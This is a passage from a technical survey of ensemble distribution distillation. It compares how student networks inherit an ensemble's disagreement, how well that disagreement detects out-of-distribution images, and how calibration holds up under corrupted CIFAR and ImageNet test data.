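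If all ensemble members agree on a batch, a student can reach zero loss while ignoring its noise. The MMD loss therefore depends on the transfer set as much as any other loss does. On CIFAR-100, the student's agreement rate was close to the ensemble's rate on the blends, which suggests that the inputs were the main limit on the student's disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the student's agreement rate was 93.71% on test images, compared with 88.08% for the ensemble on the blends, so the student failed to reproduce some of the disagreement it was shown.

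The student takes up 43.7 megabytes, about the same as one member. On a single graphics card, 120 draws took 0.020 seconds, compared with 4.075 seconds for the 120 networks. Training is less convenient. Limited memory restricted Penso and colleagues to comparing eight members with eight draws at a time. The results also depended considerably on the similarity measure's length scale, which sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar, and the best values differed between datasets.

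The MMD doesn't guarantee a sensible spread by itself. Penso and colleagues also tested an older student by Cui and colleagues, which uses the MMD to fit a Dirichlet. On CIFAR-10, its averaged prediction was 83.81% accurate, but its agreement rate was 12.95%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

### Flow matching and latent factors

Three student models from 2025 replace the Dirichlet with other descriptions of the ensemble. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching*, Jonggeon Park, Giung Nam and colleagues use flow matching, a technique from image generation. A network learns to move a random starting point step by step until it becomes a prediction that a member might have made. During training, the network receives a point partway between noise and a member's actual prediction, and learns the direction from the noise to the prediction. Different starting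 points can end in different clusters of predictions, so the method can in principle represent the three-class ensemble above.

The deep latent factor model is simpler. For a single output, it describes the members as

f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · Z,

where the student network computes the mean μ(x) and a list of loadings Φ(x), and Z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. One draw of Z gives one member's output for every x. In the earlier example with the members x and x², one factor is enough, with μ(x) = (x + x²)/2 and Φ(x) = (x − x²)/2. Z = 1 gives the first member and Z = −1 the second. The example also shows that the model can't do without good inputs, because Φ is zero at both training points, x = 0 and x = 1.

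For classification, the normal distribution is over the logits. It has only one peak, but the softmax can turn it into something like two clusters. If the difference between two classes' logits is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, about 58% of draws give one of the two classes a probability above 0.9.

Training alternates between estimating each member's Z and updating the network (expectation-maximization). Hydra's heads play a similar role to the Z values, but Hydra fits them as fixed weights along with the body. The latent factor paper argues that this biases the result, so it averages over the possible values of Z instead.

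The paper compares its student with several others on CIFAR:

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble | 94.24% | 0.154 | 81.36% | 0.717 |
| Separate small networks | 92.87% | 0.238 | 79.29% | 1.041 |
| Hydra | 93.16% | 0.266 | 77.42% | 1.291 |
| LatentBE | 93.25% | 0.248 | 79.58% | 1.011 |
| Dirichlet with proxy targets | 90.92% | 0.286 | 67.62% | 1.236 |
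| Flow matching | 90.62% | 0.286 | 64.17% | 1.674 |
| Deep latent factor model | 93.40% | 0.225 | 79.68% | 0.897 |

The latent factor student has the best NLL and accuracy of the students on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper also claims that it is consistently ahead on uncertainty, but the proxy-target Dirichlet had a lower ECE on both datasets (2.08% against 2.79% on CIFAR-10, and 7.35% against 9.45% on CIFAR-100). The flow-matching result comes from a rival group's rerun, so it is weak evidence against the method. The table reports neither agreement rates nor OOD detection, so it doesn't show which student kept the most disagreement.

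The latent factor paper considers the choice of transfer inputs, which it calls design points. It proves that, for sufficiently smooth functions, the student's error at a new input is at most its error at the nearest design point plus a constant times the distance to that point. It therefore recommends inputs that resemble the test data, such as validation images the teachers haven't trained on. The paper tests the choice of design points separately, but the table has only one result per method, so for both the latent factor method and flow matching it can't separate the effect of the inputs from that of the student's form.

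Validation images should expose more disagreement than training images, but Penso and colleagues found that there are usually too few of them to train an accurate student. The error bound is also not very informative for OOD inputs, which are far from every validation image.

### Credal intervals

In Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues' method, the student predicts a range of probabilities for each class. The teacher's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives the class. The student outputs the length of each range, a single prediction inside the ranges that is used to choose a class, and a number between 0 and 1 that sets the prediction's position within them. The ranges define a credal set, which contains every prediction that fits inside all the ranges. Total uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set, data uncertainty is the lowest, and knowledge uncertainty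 is the difference.

For members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), both classes' probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the credal measure of knowledge uncertainty is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, the same as the mutual information. For the three-class ensemble, the third class keeps its probability of 0.01 instead of rising to 0.23 as in the Dirichlet fit. However, the ranges don't record how many members made each prediction, so a single outlying member can determine the result. If three members at (0.5, 0.5) join the original two, the mutual information falls to 0.147 nats, but the credal measure stays at 0.368.

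Wang and colleagues distilled five-member ensembles using only the CIFAR-10 training images with ordinary augmentation. Their VGG-16 student detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.909 for the annealed Dirichlet student, though both scores varied by more than 0.02 between runs. The temperature of 2.5 may have helped the student succeed with training images alone, because it learns the softened ranges. For members with logits of (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), the range of probabilities for the second class is 0.0003 wide at T = 1 and 0.021 wide at T = 2.5, which here is over 70 times wider.

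The same softening narrows the ranges where members contradict each other. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 shrinks to 0.29 to 0.71, and the student has no temperature for its range lengths that could undo this after training.

Wang and colleagues varied the ensemble size, the temperature and the network, but not the transfer set. They also warn that the loss on the range lengths could become unstable with 100 or 1,000 classes, where most probabilities are close to zero.

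## Whether the disagreement helps to detect unfamiliar inputs

Most of the methods so far try to pass the ensemble's disagreement on to the student, largely because disagreement is supposed to mark unfamiliar inputs. But a student that matches only the average prediction already gives total uncertainty, and an ordinary network gives the entropy of its own predictions without any teacher. For OOD detection, disagreement is worth preserving only if it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than these simpler scores do.

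### Ambiguous images and confident mistakes

If the familiar images have clear labels, the members are sure about nearly all of them, so both total and knowledge uncertainty are close to zero. An unfamiliar image on which the members contradict one another then scores high on both, because knowledge uncertainty is part of total uncertainty. The two scores should therefore rank such images in much the same order.

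The rankings differ when many familiar images are ambiguous. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason not to rely on the ensemble's averaged confidence. Members that have learned how ambiguous an image is give it low confidence, even though they trained on many images like it.

The table shows a cat-and-dog classifier with two members.

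| Image | Members' probabilities for "cat" | Total uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet, familiar but ambiguous | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| Truck, members contradict each other | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Truck, both members unsure | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.693 | 0.005 |
| Truck, both members sure it is a cat | 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The first truck and the blurred pet have the same total uncertainty, but the truck's knowledge uncertainty is 18 times higher. People who recommend disagreement as a score have this case in mind. The second truck also ties with the pet on total uncertainty, but its knowledge uncertainty is lower than the pet's, so knowledge uncertainty is worse than total uncertainty at detecting this truck.

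Neither score detects the last truck as unfamiliar. The blurred pet has higher total uncertainty than the truck and also higher knowledge uncertainty, since members rarely agree perfectly on an ambiguous image. A clear photograph of a cat could produce the same two predictions as this truck, so no score computed from the predictions can distinguish the two images.

The decomposition by Alamri and colleagues has a separate term for such mistakes. With log loss, their expected risk is

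KL(p̄ ‖ p) + knowledge uncertainty + average entropy,

where p is the true distribution over the classes. Suppose both members give 0.99 and 0.98 to "cat" for an oddly lit dog, whose true distribution is (0.01, 0.99). The first term is 4.46 nats and the other two add up to 0.078. Only those two can be computed from the members alone, so nearly all of the risk is invisible to anyone who doesn't know the right answer.

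### Five networks on 200 ImageNet classes

How often each case occurs has to be measured. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks from different random starts on 200 of ImageNet's classes. They tested detection on nine sets of unfamiliar images. The nearest, Near-ImageNet-200, contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the 200. The others include species photographs from iNaturalist, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise.

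They compared scores based on entropy with the energy score, which uses a network's logits v₁, …, v_K directly:

U = −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ).

It is low if at least one class has a large logit. The table gives the AUROC for each score. The single-network figures are averages over the five networks.

| Score | Mean over nine sets | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
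| Single network, energy | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.908 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| Ensemble, knowledge uncertainty | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 0.902 | 0.776 | 0.924 |

Knowledge uncertainty was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, with the threshold set to classify 95% of one kind of image correctly, knowledge uncertainty misclassified 90% of the other kind, compared with 59% for a single network's entropy. Average entropy, which does not include disagreement, did about as well as total uncertainty.

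Xia and Bouganis explain that the members were usually unsure about unfamiliar images, and unsure members can't disagree much, as with the second truck. They also found that knowledge uncertainty hardly differed between familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members had the same average entropy. It also varied much less than average entropy did, so it contributed little to the total. They note that *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows similar distributions but frames them differently and draws different conclusions.

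The exception was ImageNet-O, where knowledge uncertainty was the best score. Its makers selected images that a trained ResNet classifies confidently even though they belong to none of its classes. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images and could therefore contradict one another. They mention a similar effect in machine translation, where a model sometimes copies an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it and is very confident in the copy. Measures of disagreement detected these failures.

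This may also explain why disagreement looked better in the experiments of Malinin and colleagues. On their two CIFAR tasks, the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty had an AUROC 0.025 to 0.128 higher than a single network's total uncertainty. Networks that have fitted a small training set almost perfectly are probably more often overconfident on unfamiliar images, so disagreement has more overconfidence to correct. But the comparison changes both the model, from one network to an ensemble, and the measure, from total uncertainty to knowledge uncertainty.

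On Near-ImageNet-200, the most realistic test of a classifier on new kinds of object, every measure scored between 0.76 and 0.80. The difference between knowledge uncertainty and a single network's entropy was well within the variation between networks. The energy score, which was the best on average, did worse than entropy here.

### Why an ensemble detects better without its disagreement

The ensemble still beat a single network when Xia and Bouganis used average entropy, so they needed another explanation for its advantage. They treat each member as a detector that classifies images as familiar or unfamiliar. The members make different mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels some of these mistakes, just as averaging predictions cancels some classification mistakes.

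Suppose member A has an entropy of 1.0 on one familiar image and 0.2 on another, while member B has 0.2 on the first and 1.0 on the second. Both have 0.8 on an unfamiliar image. Each member's entropy is therefore higher on the unfamiliar image than on only one of the two familiar ones. The average entropy is 0.6 for each familiar image and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one, so it is higher on the unfamiliar image than on both familiar ones.

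If this explanation is right, averaging should also improve other scores. Average energy did reach a mean AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.886 for one network. However, a single network's energy was slightly better on average than the ensemble's total uncertainty. For images far from the training data, choosing a better score can improve detection as much as training four more networks.

### Training the members to disagree

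Ordinary ensembles may contain too little disagreement. Țifrea and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts on two-dimensional data often become very similar classifiers. Their remedy, described earlier, is to train each member to give an unlabeled batch its own arbitrary label, and to stop early. For a two-layer network and clustered data, they prove that training can be stopped at a point where the members disagree on the new images but not on the familiar ones. In practice, they stop when accuracy on validation images starts to fall.

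They measure disagreement as the total variation distance between two members' predictions (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities), averaged over all pairs of members. The next table compares it with total uncertainty for five-member ensembles. In the last three rows, the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different classes of the same dataset.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Ordinary ensemble, total uncertainty | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Trained to disagree, total uncertainty | Trained to disagree, disagreement |
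|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| SVHN, split classes | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, split classes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, split classes | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

For ordinary ensembles, disagreement and total uncertainty performed nearly equally well, and disagreement was never better. This fits the argument about label noise, since most images in these datasets have a clear label. For the members trained to disagree, disagreement was much better on average, and total uncertainty was worse than in an ordinary ensemble.

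The 0.36 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN means that total uncertainty ranked most pairs the wrong way round. A plausible reason is that total uncertainty has a low maximum when an ensemble has few members and each is confident. If five members are each certain of a different label, the entropy of their average prediction is ln 5 = 1.61 nats. If all five spread their probability evenly over the same six classes, the entropy is ln 6 = 1.79 nats. An ambiguous familiar image can therefore score higher than an unfamiliar one on which the members disagree completely, even though the total variation distance is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

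The method also had an average AUROC of 0.91 on a set of medical imaging tests, compared with 0.85 for the best rival. These are impressive results on inputs close to the training data, but the training batch contained examples of the unfamiliar inputs that the detector had to find.

Rubinstein and colleagues tried to remove that requirement by making members disagree on hard images from the training set itself. If two members give probabilities p and q to the class that the first one predicts, their extra loss is

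−ln( p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) ).

The loss is 1.71 when two members both give the class a probability of 0.9, and 0.20 when one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. Its weight on an image is the ensemble's classification loss on that image divided by the square of the batch's average classification loss. An image with four times the average classification loss gets a weight of 8 if the average is 0.5, but only 0.8 if it is 5. Early in training, when the ensemble's classification loss is high on all images, the weights are therefore small and the loss does little to make the members disagree.

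All five members used the same pretrained vision transformer and differed only in its last two layers. For detection, Rubinstein and colleagues defined a predictive diversity score, which is the highest probability that any member gives to each class, averaged over the classes. With two members, it ranks images exactly as the total variation distance does. The table shows some of their ImageNet results.

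| Ensemble | Score | Accuracy | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Confidence | 85.4% | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Ordinary | Averaged confidence | 85.5% | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Ordinary | Predictive diversity | 85.5% | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Varied training settings | Averaged confidence | 85.5% | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Varied training settings | Predictive diversity | 85.5% | 0.926 | 0.889 |
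| Trained to disagree | Averaged confidence | 77.5% | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| Trained to disagree | Predictive diversity | 82.9% | 0.977 | 0.941 |

Disagreement was almost useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs in the ordinary ensemble, but it was the best score in the ensemble trained to disagree. It probably did worse than usual in the ordinary ensemble because the members shared all but their last two layers. Compared with varying the training settings and using averaged confidence, training for disagreement and using it as the score improved detection by 0.008 on iNaturalist and 0.018 on OpenImages, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

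The version that best detected altered familiar photographs lost far more accuracy. Its accuracy was 1.0% because its five members gave different labels to practically every familiar image, so it could be used only as a detector alongside a separate classifier. Rubinstein and colleagues also chose which versions to report by how well they detected each kind of unfamiliar image on the test sets, which probably makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

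The result also depends on the measure of disagreement. On the ensemble trained to disagree, mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.586 on iNaturalist and 0.576 on OpenImages, while average energy matched predictive diversity on iNaturalist at 0.977. Increasing the ensemble from five to 50 members lowered the AUROC from 0.977 to 0.934 on iNaturalist and from 0.941 to 0.878 on OpenImages. With a ResNet-18 in place of the transformer, training for disagreement raised the AUROC by only 0.008 to 0.016 over an ordinary ensemble.

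Distillation is also less necessary for such an ensemble, because its members share all but the last two layers. The shared layers run once for all five members, and only the last two run five times.

### Distilled students and the SVHN house numbers

Penso and colleagues tested their distilled students on SVHN. They scored each image by the student's knowledge uncertainty and drew ROC curves, which plot the share of unfamiliar images caught against the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as the detection threshold varies. Their noise-input student generally had the best curve, but they give no AUROC values, so it is hard to judge how much better it was.

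They also chose each method's settings by accuracy on validation images, and note that some of the models could have kept more diversity at lower accuracy. The curves therefore compare students tuned for classification, which is reasonable for most uses but may understate how well a rival method could detect unfamiliar inputs.

Nam and colleagues measured the average entropy of the predictions on SVHN. For their CIFAR-100 networks, it was 2.072 nats for the student and 2.093 for the ensemble, a difference of 1%. They took high entropy as a good sign because a network should be unsure about images from classes it has never seen.

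However, like the histograms of Englesson and Azizpour, this figure covers only the unfamiliar images, while detection depends on how a network's outputs for them differ from its outputs for familiar images. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the same eight classes for every image, familiar or not, has an entropy of ln 8 = 2.079. This is closer to the ensemble's entropy than the student's is, but the network's AUROC is only 0.5.

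An average entropy also hides the spread across images. Suppose every familiar image has an entropy of 0.5. If every house number has an entropy of 2.07, the AUROC is 1. If half of the house numbers have 4.14 and the other half have 0, the average is still 2.07 but the AUROC is 0.5. And because each entropy is computed from an averaged prediction, it doesn't measure disagreement. The match with the ensemble is therefore good evidence that the student is about as unsure as its teachers on house numbers, but it doesn't show whether the student kept their disagreement.

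SVHN is also an easy test for many detectors. Țifrea and colleagues tested the Gram method, which uses a network's internal features. Its AUROC was 1.00 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, but 0.67 when the network was trained on half of CIFAR-10's classes and the unfamiliar images came from the other half. An ordinary ensemble scored 0.92 and 0.80 on the same two tests. A student's score on SVHN may be a poor guide to how it would handle a new kind of animal.

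### The limit on what a student can inherit

On the nine sets of Xia and Bouganis, a student that perfectly copied the knowledge uncertainty of the five ResNet-50 networks would have a mean AUROC of 0.835. One ordinary network has 0.860 without distillation, and a perfect copy of the averaged prediction would have 0.882. For these networks, the averaged prediction is the better target, and a student that learns only this prediction is also the simplest to train.

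The same limit applies to the transfer set. If the members are all unsure about an auxiliary image, its target has high total uncertainty but low knowledge uncertainty, and a student that learns both will rank similar images as unfamiliar only by total uncertainty. Disagreement becomes a useful target on images where each member is confident but their predictions conflict.

A student can still detect unfamiliar inputs better than its ensemble without copying the ensemble more faithfully. This can happen by chance or through the student's own bias, as when the Dirichlet student narrowly beat its teachers on TinyImageNet. It can also happen because the student learns from another source, such as the flat targets of a Prior Network.

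Ordinary distillation doesn't pass on the energy score. Adding 3 to all of a student's logits for one image lowers its energy by 3 but leaves every probability unchanged, so the distillation loss stays the same. A student can therefore match its teachers' predictions exactly on the whole transfer set and still have energies unrelated to theirs. To inherit the best average score in the ResNet-50 experiment, the student would need an extra loss term that compares its energy with the members' average energy on each transfer input.

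## Calibration when the test data shift

Detecting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how a student ranks inputs by uncertainty. Calibration also depends on the level of its confidence, so a student can be good at one and bad at the other.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier is tested on 100 sharp photographs and 100 blurred ones. It is 90% confident on every sharp photograph and gets 90 right, and it is 60% confident on every blurred one and gets 60 right. Its ECE is zero, and its confidence separates the two kinds of photograph perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Halving all its logits lowers its confidence to 75% on the sharp photographs and 55% on the blurred ones, without changing the predicted classes. The AUROC is still 1 because every blurred photograph still has lower confidence than every sharp one, but the ECE rises to 0.10.

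The ImageNet students of Ryabinin and colleagues showed a similar pattern. On corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, their Dirichlet student was better calibrated than their mean student, with an ECE of 0.045 against 0.059. But it was slightly worse at ranking corrupted images above the originals by total uncertainty, with an AUROC of 0.801 against 0.808.

### Why an ensemble stays better calibrated

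Calibration depends only on the averaged prediction, but disagreement affects that average. Suppose four members each give "dog" a probability of 0.95 for a sharp photograph. On a blurred copy, three members still give 0.95 and the fourth gives 0.05. The average drops from 0.95 to 0.725, although no member has become less confident. A student trained only on images where the members agree is never trained on a target lowered by disagreement.

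*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard evidence on ensembles under shift. It compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images altered with 16 types of corruption at five strengths. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption got stronger. The methods had similarly low ECE at low strengths, but at higher strengths ensembles of ten networks had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy.

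Unlike ensembling, doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption in the experiments by Ovadia and colleagues. Most of the ensemble's gain came from the first five members. The ensemble did not always do best, however. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the network's weights did best under strong shift, although it was the least accurate on ordinary digits.

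Later experiments mostly agree with these results. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a different network, four ensemble members and much shorter training, and closely reproduced the 2019 results for single networks and ensembles. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tested a pretrained vision transformer on corrupted ImageNet images. The single network's ECE rose from 4% to 10% as the corruption got stronger, while the ensemble's stayed at about 1% to 2%.

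*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites studies in which ensembles were better calibrated than single networks on ordinary test images and others in which they were not. Both results are possible because an ensemble's confidence, the highest probability in its averaged prediction, is never greater than the average confidence of its members. Averaging therefore helps when the members are overconfident, as networks usually are on corrupted images, but can make the ensemble underconfident when they are already well calibrated.

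### Distilled students on corrupted CIFAR images

Most tests of distilled students under shift use CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow, frost and pixelation, to the 10,000 ordinary test images, each at five strengths, which gives 750,000 images per dataset. The original labels still apply, so researchers can measure accuracy and ECE as usual.

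In their 2022 paper, Nam and colleagues tested students of four teachers on these images. The table gives averages over all types and strengths, without temperature scaling.

| Model | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 51.08% | 0.114 | 73.18% | 0.092 |
| Plain distillation | 48.79% | 0.341 | 72.49% | 0.202 |
| Dirichlet student with proxy targets | 48.67% | 0.350 | 71.05% | 0.217 |
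| Averaged subnetworks (LatentBE) | 50.03% | 0.321 | 72.73% | 0.203 |
| LatentBE with ConfODS | 47.17% | 0.326 | 70.18% | 0.200 |
| LatentBE with TDiv−SDiv | 51.36% | 0.208 | 73.22% | 0.171 |

Plain distillation transferred most of the ensemble's accuracy but very little of its calibration. On CIFAR-100-C, the student's ECE was three times the ensemble's. If the student was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was about 83% on CIFAR-100-C, where its accuracy was 49%, and 92% on ordinary test images, where its accuracy was 79%. On that assumption, corruption lowered the student's accuracy by 30 percentage points but its confidence by only about 9. The ensemble's average confidence on the corrupted images was about 62%.

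TDiv−SDiv improved the LatentBE student's ECE, closing 55% of its gap to the ensemble on CIFAR-100-C and 29% on CIFAR-10-C. The student was also as accurate as its four teachers on both datasets.

ConfODS left the ECE practically unchanged on corrupted images and lowered accuracy by nearly 3 percentage points on CIFAR-100-C and by about 2.5 on CIFAR-10-C. On clean images, it had barely lowered accuracy and had slightly improved the unscaled ECE. Blur or frost probably changes an image quite differently from ConfODS's small perturbations, but the same is true of TDiv−SDiv's, so this can't fully explain why the clean-image results didn't hold on corrupted images.

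### The earlier ODS results

In 2021, Nam and colleagues reported much better results for ODS on CIFAR-100-C. Their table also includes the Brier score, the squared error between the predicted probabilities and a prediction that puts probability 1 on the true class. Like the NLL, it is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes less severely. These figures are also without temperature scaling.

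| Model | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C Brier | CIFAR-100-C ECE | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C Brier | CIFAR-10-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 53.86% | 0.609 | 0.096 | 73.51% | 0.380 | 0.093 |
| BatchEnsemble without distillation | 52.36% | 0.708 | 0.255 | 70.39% | 0.485 | 0.204 |
| Plain distillation | 53.00% | 0.677 | 0.216 | 72.68% | 0.455 | 0.196 |
| Gaussian noise | 52.81% | 0.682 | 0.218 | 72.71% | 0.453 | 0.194 |
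| ODS | 53.87% | 0.614 | 0.104 | 70.50% | 0.462 | 0.178 |
| ConfODS | 54.19% | 0.610 | 0.101 | 70.80% | 0.459 | 0.180 |

On CIFAR-100-C, the ODS student nearly matched the ensemble on every measure. On CIFAR-10-C, it had a lower ECE than the student from plain distillation, but it was about 2 points less accurate and its Brier score was no better. The lower ECE came from lower confidence rather than better predictions overall. Adding Gaussian noise to the distillation inputs changed almost nothing on either dataset, as on clean images.

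On CIFAR-100-C, ConfODS had an ECE of 0.101 in 2021, against 0.216 for the plain student, and 0.326 in 2022, against 0.341. The corrupted images were the same, but the 2021 experiment used much larger networks, kept the student's subnetworks separate and distilled at a temperature of 1 instead of 4. Neither paper varies these settings one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The comparison shows that a perturbation's benefit under shift can depend heavily on the rest of the training setup.

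### Students that learn the spread

Ryabinin and colleagues used only the ImageNet training images to train their mean student and their Dirichlet student with proxy targets. They measured ECE on the original test images and on three shifted sets. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions such as drawings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

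| Model | Original images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.048 | 0.113 | 0.213 | 0.511 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.098 | 0.420 |
| Mean student | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.161 | 0.466 |
| Dirichlet student | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.118 | 0.428 |

The two students were equally well calibrated on the original images, and their accuracy was nearly identical on all four sets. The Dirichlet student had the lower ECE on every shifted set. On ImageNet-C, its advantage appeared at the strongest corruptions. Both students had a much lower ECE than a single network, so even plain distillation on training images transferred some calibration.

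*A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) also reports good calibration in a student that learns the ensemble's spread. The student predicts a normal distribution over the members' logits. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images from the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues, its ECE was comparable to the ensemble's, although its accuracy on uncorrupted images was slightly lower.

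These results conflict with the 2022 table, where the Dirichlet student with proxy targets had the worst ECE on both datasets. Nam and colleagues argue that four teachers are too few to estimate the Dirichlet's parameters accurately, and Ryabinin and colleagues used ten. Another possible reason is that networks fit CIFAR more closely than ImageNet, so the teachers' predictions on CIFAR have almost no spread for a Dirichlet student to learn.

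### What temperature scaling on clean images could supply

A student can be overconfident on corrupted images because it is overconfident in general, because its confidence falls too slowly as its accuracy drops, or both. A temperature fitted on clean validation images can correct the general overconfidence, which also helps on corrupted images. It can't correct the slow fall in confidence, because clean images don't show how accuracy drops under shift.

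Suppose there are two classes, and a student is right on 88% of clean images and 70% of blurred ones. Its two logits are 4 apart on every clean image and 3 apart on every blurred one, so it is 98% confident on clean images and 95% confident on blurred ones. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence on clean images to 88%, which matches its accuracy. Its confidence on blurred images falls to 82%, which is 12 points too high instead of 25. Calibrating the student on blurred images would take a temperature of about 3.5, but that would leave it about 12 points underconfident on clean ones, so no single temperature calibrates it on both.

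A second student might have logits that are 2 apart on clean images and 1.5 apart on blurred ones. It would look far better calibrated than the first student, but scaling the first student's logits would make the two identical. If the second student's logits were instead 0.85 apart on blurred images, it would be 70% confident on them, and no temperature fitted on clean images could give the first student the same result. A perturbation has improved calibration under shift beyond what scaling can do only if a temperature fitted on clean images cannot reproduce the improvement.

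On clean CIFAR-100 images, TDiv−SDiv's advantage in ECE came almost entirely from reducing general overconfidence, since scaling shrank it from 0.057 to 0.005. Nam and colleagues did not scale the students in their corruption tables, so those tables do not separate this effect from any advantage that would remain after scaling.

We can roughly estimate the effect of temperature scaling by treating each student as if it had only two classes and gave every image in a test set its average confidence on that set. The temperature that makes a student's confidence on clean images equal its accuracy there is then applied to the corrupted images. Under these assumptions, the ECE on CIFAR-100-C would be about 0.20 without perturbation and 0.16 with TDiv−SDiv, so the advantage would shrink from 0.113 to about 0.045. For the 2021 students, the plain student's ECE would fall from 0.216 to about 0.15,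 while the ODS student, already well calibrated on clean images, would stay near 0.10. These estimates ignore the spread of confidence within each test set and the other 98 classes, so the true figures could be quite different. They suggest that scaling would remove more than half of the reported advantage, but not all of it.

Accuracy is easier to judge because scaling doesn't affect it. Scaling therefore could not have produced the 1.3-point accuracy gain from TDiv−SDiv on CIFAR-100-C, or reversed the accuracy losses from ConfODS.

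The ImageNet students of Ryabinin and colleagues are better evidence than the CIFAR students. The mean student and the Dirichlet student each have an ECE of 0.016 on the original images, so temperature scaling could correct little there, yet their ECEs differ by 0.043 on ImageNet-R and 0.038 on ImageNet-A. The difference of 0.014 on ImageNet-C is less conclusive because it could arise if the mean student were slightly overconfident on the original images and the Dirichlet student slightly underconfident.

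Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling under shift, though not on distilled students. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scaling lowered a single network's ECE considerably, but the scaled network's ECE still rose steeply as the corruption got stronger, and ensembles generally did better. On a dataset of 37 million online ads, where they simulated shift by replacing some of the categorical features with random values, the scaled network had a worse Brier score than the unscaled one.

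Scaling can do more if some of the validation images are corrupted. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) calibrates networks on the original validation images and five increasingly pixelated copies. This improved calibration on other types of corruption, which neither training nor calibration had included. The choice of corruption for the validation images made little difference. Pixelating a few thousand images takes almost no computation, so a plain student calibrated this way is the fair baseline for any method that claims better calibration under shift. None of the distillation results above include this baseline.

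### Mixup and the effect of lower confidence

Because networks are usually overconfident on corrupted images, almost anything that lowers their confidence improves their ECE there. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found this effect in ensembles whose members were trained on mixup images. Mixup and averaging both lower confidence, and together they lower it too far on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10-C, however, the members were overconfident enough that the combination still had a low ECE. A method can therefore have a low ECE under shift but be poorly calibrated on familiar images, so a test should report ECE on both.

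Too much mixing can worsen calibration even on corrupted test data. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports that stronger mixing can raise the calibration error substantially. Networks trained with NoisyMix, a relative of mixup, had an ECE of 20.76% on CIFAR-10-C. The paper's method, which trains against harder variations of the data, reduced it to 7.77% with almost no change in accuracy. These networks were trained on blended labels, so the effect may be weaker in distillation.

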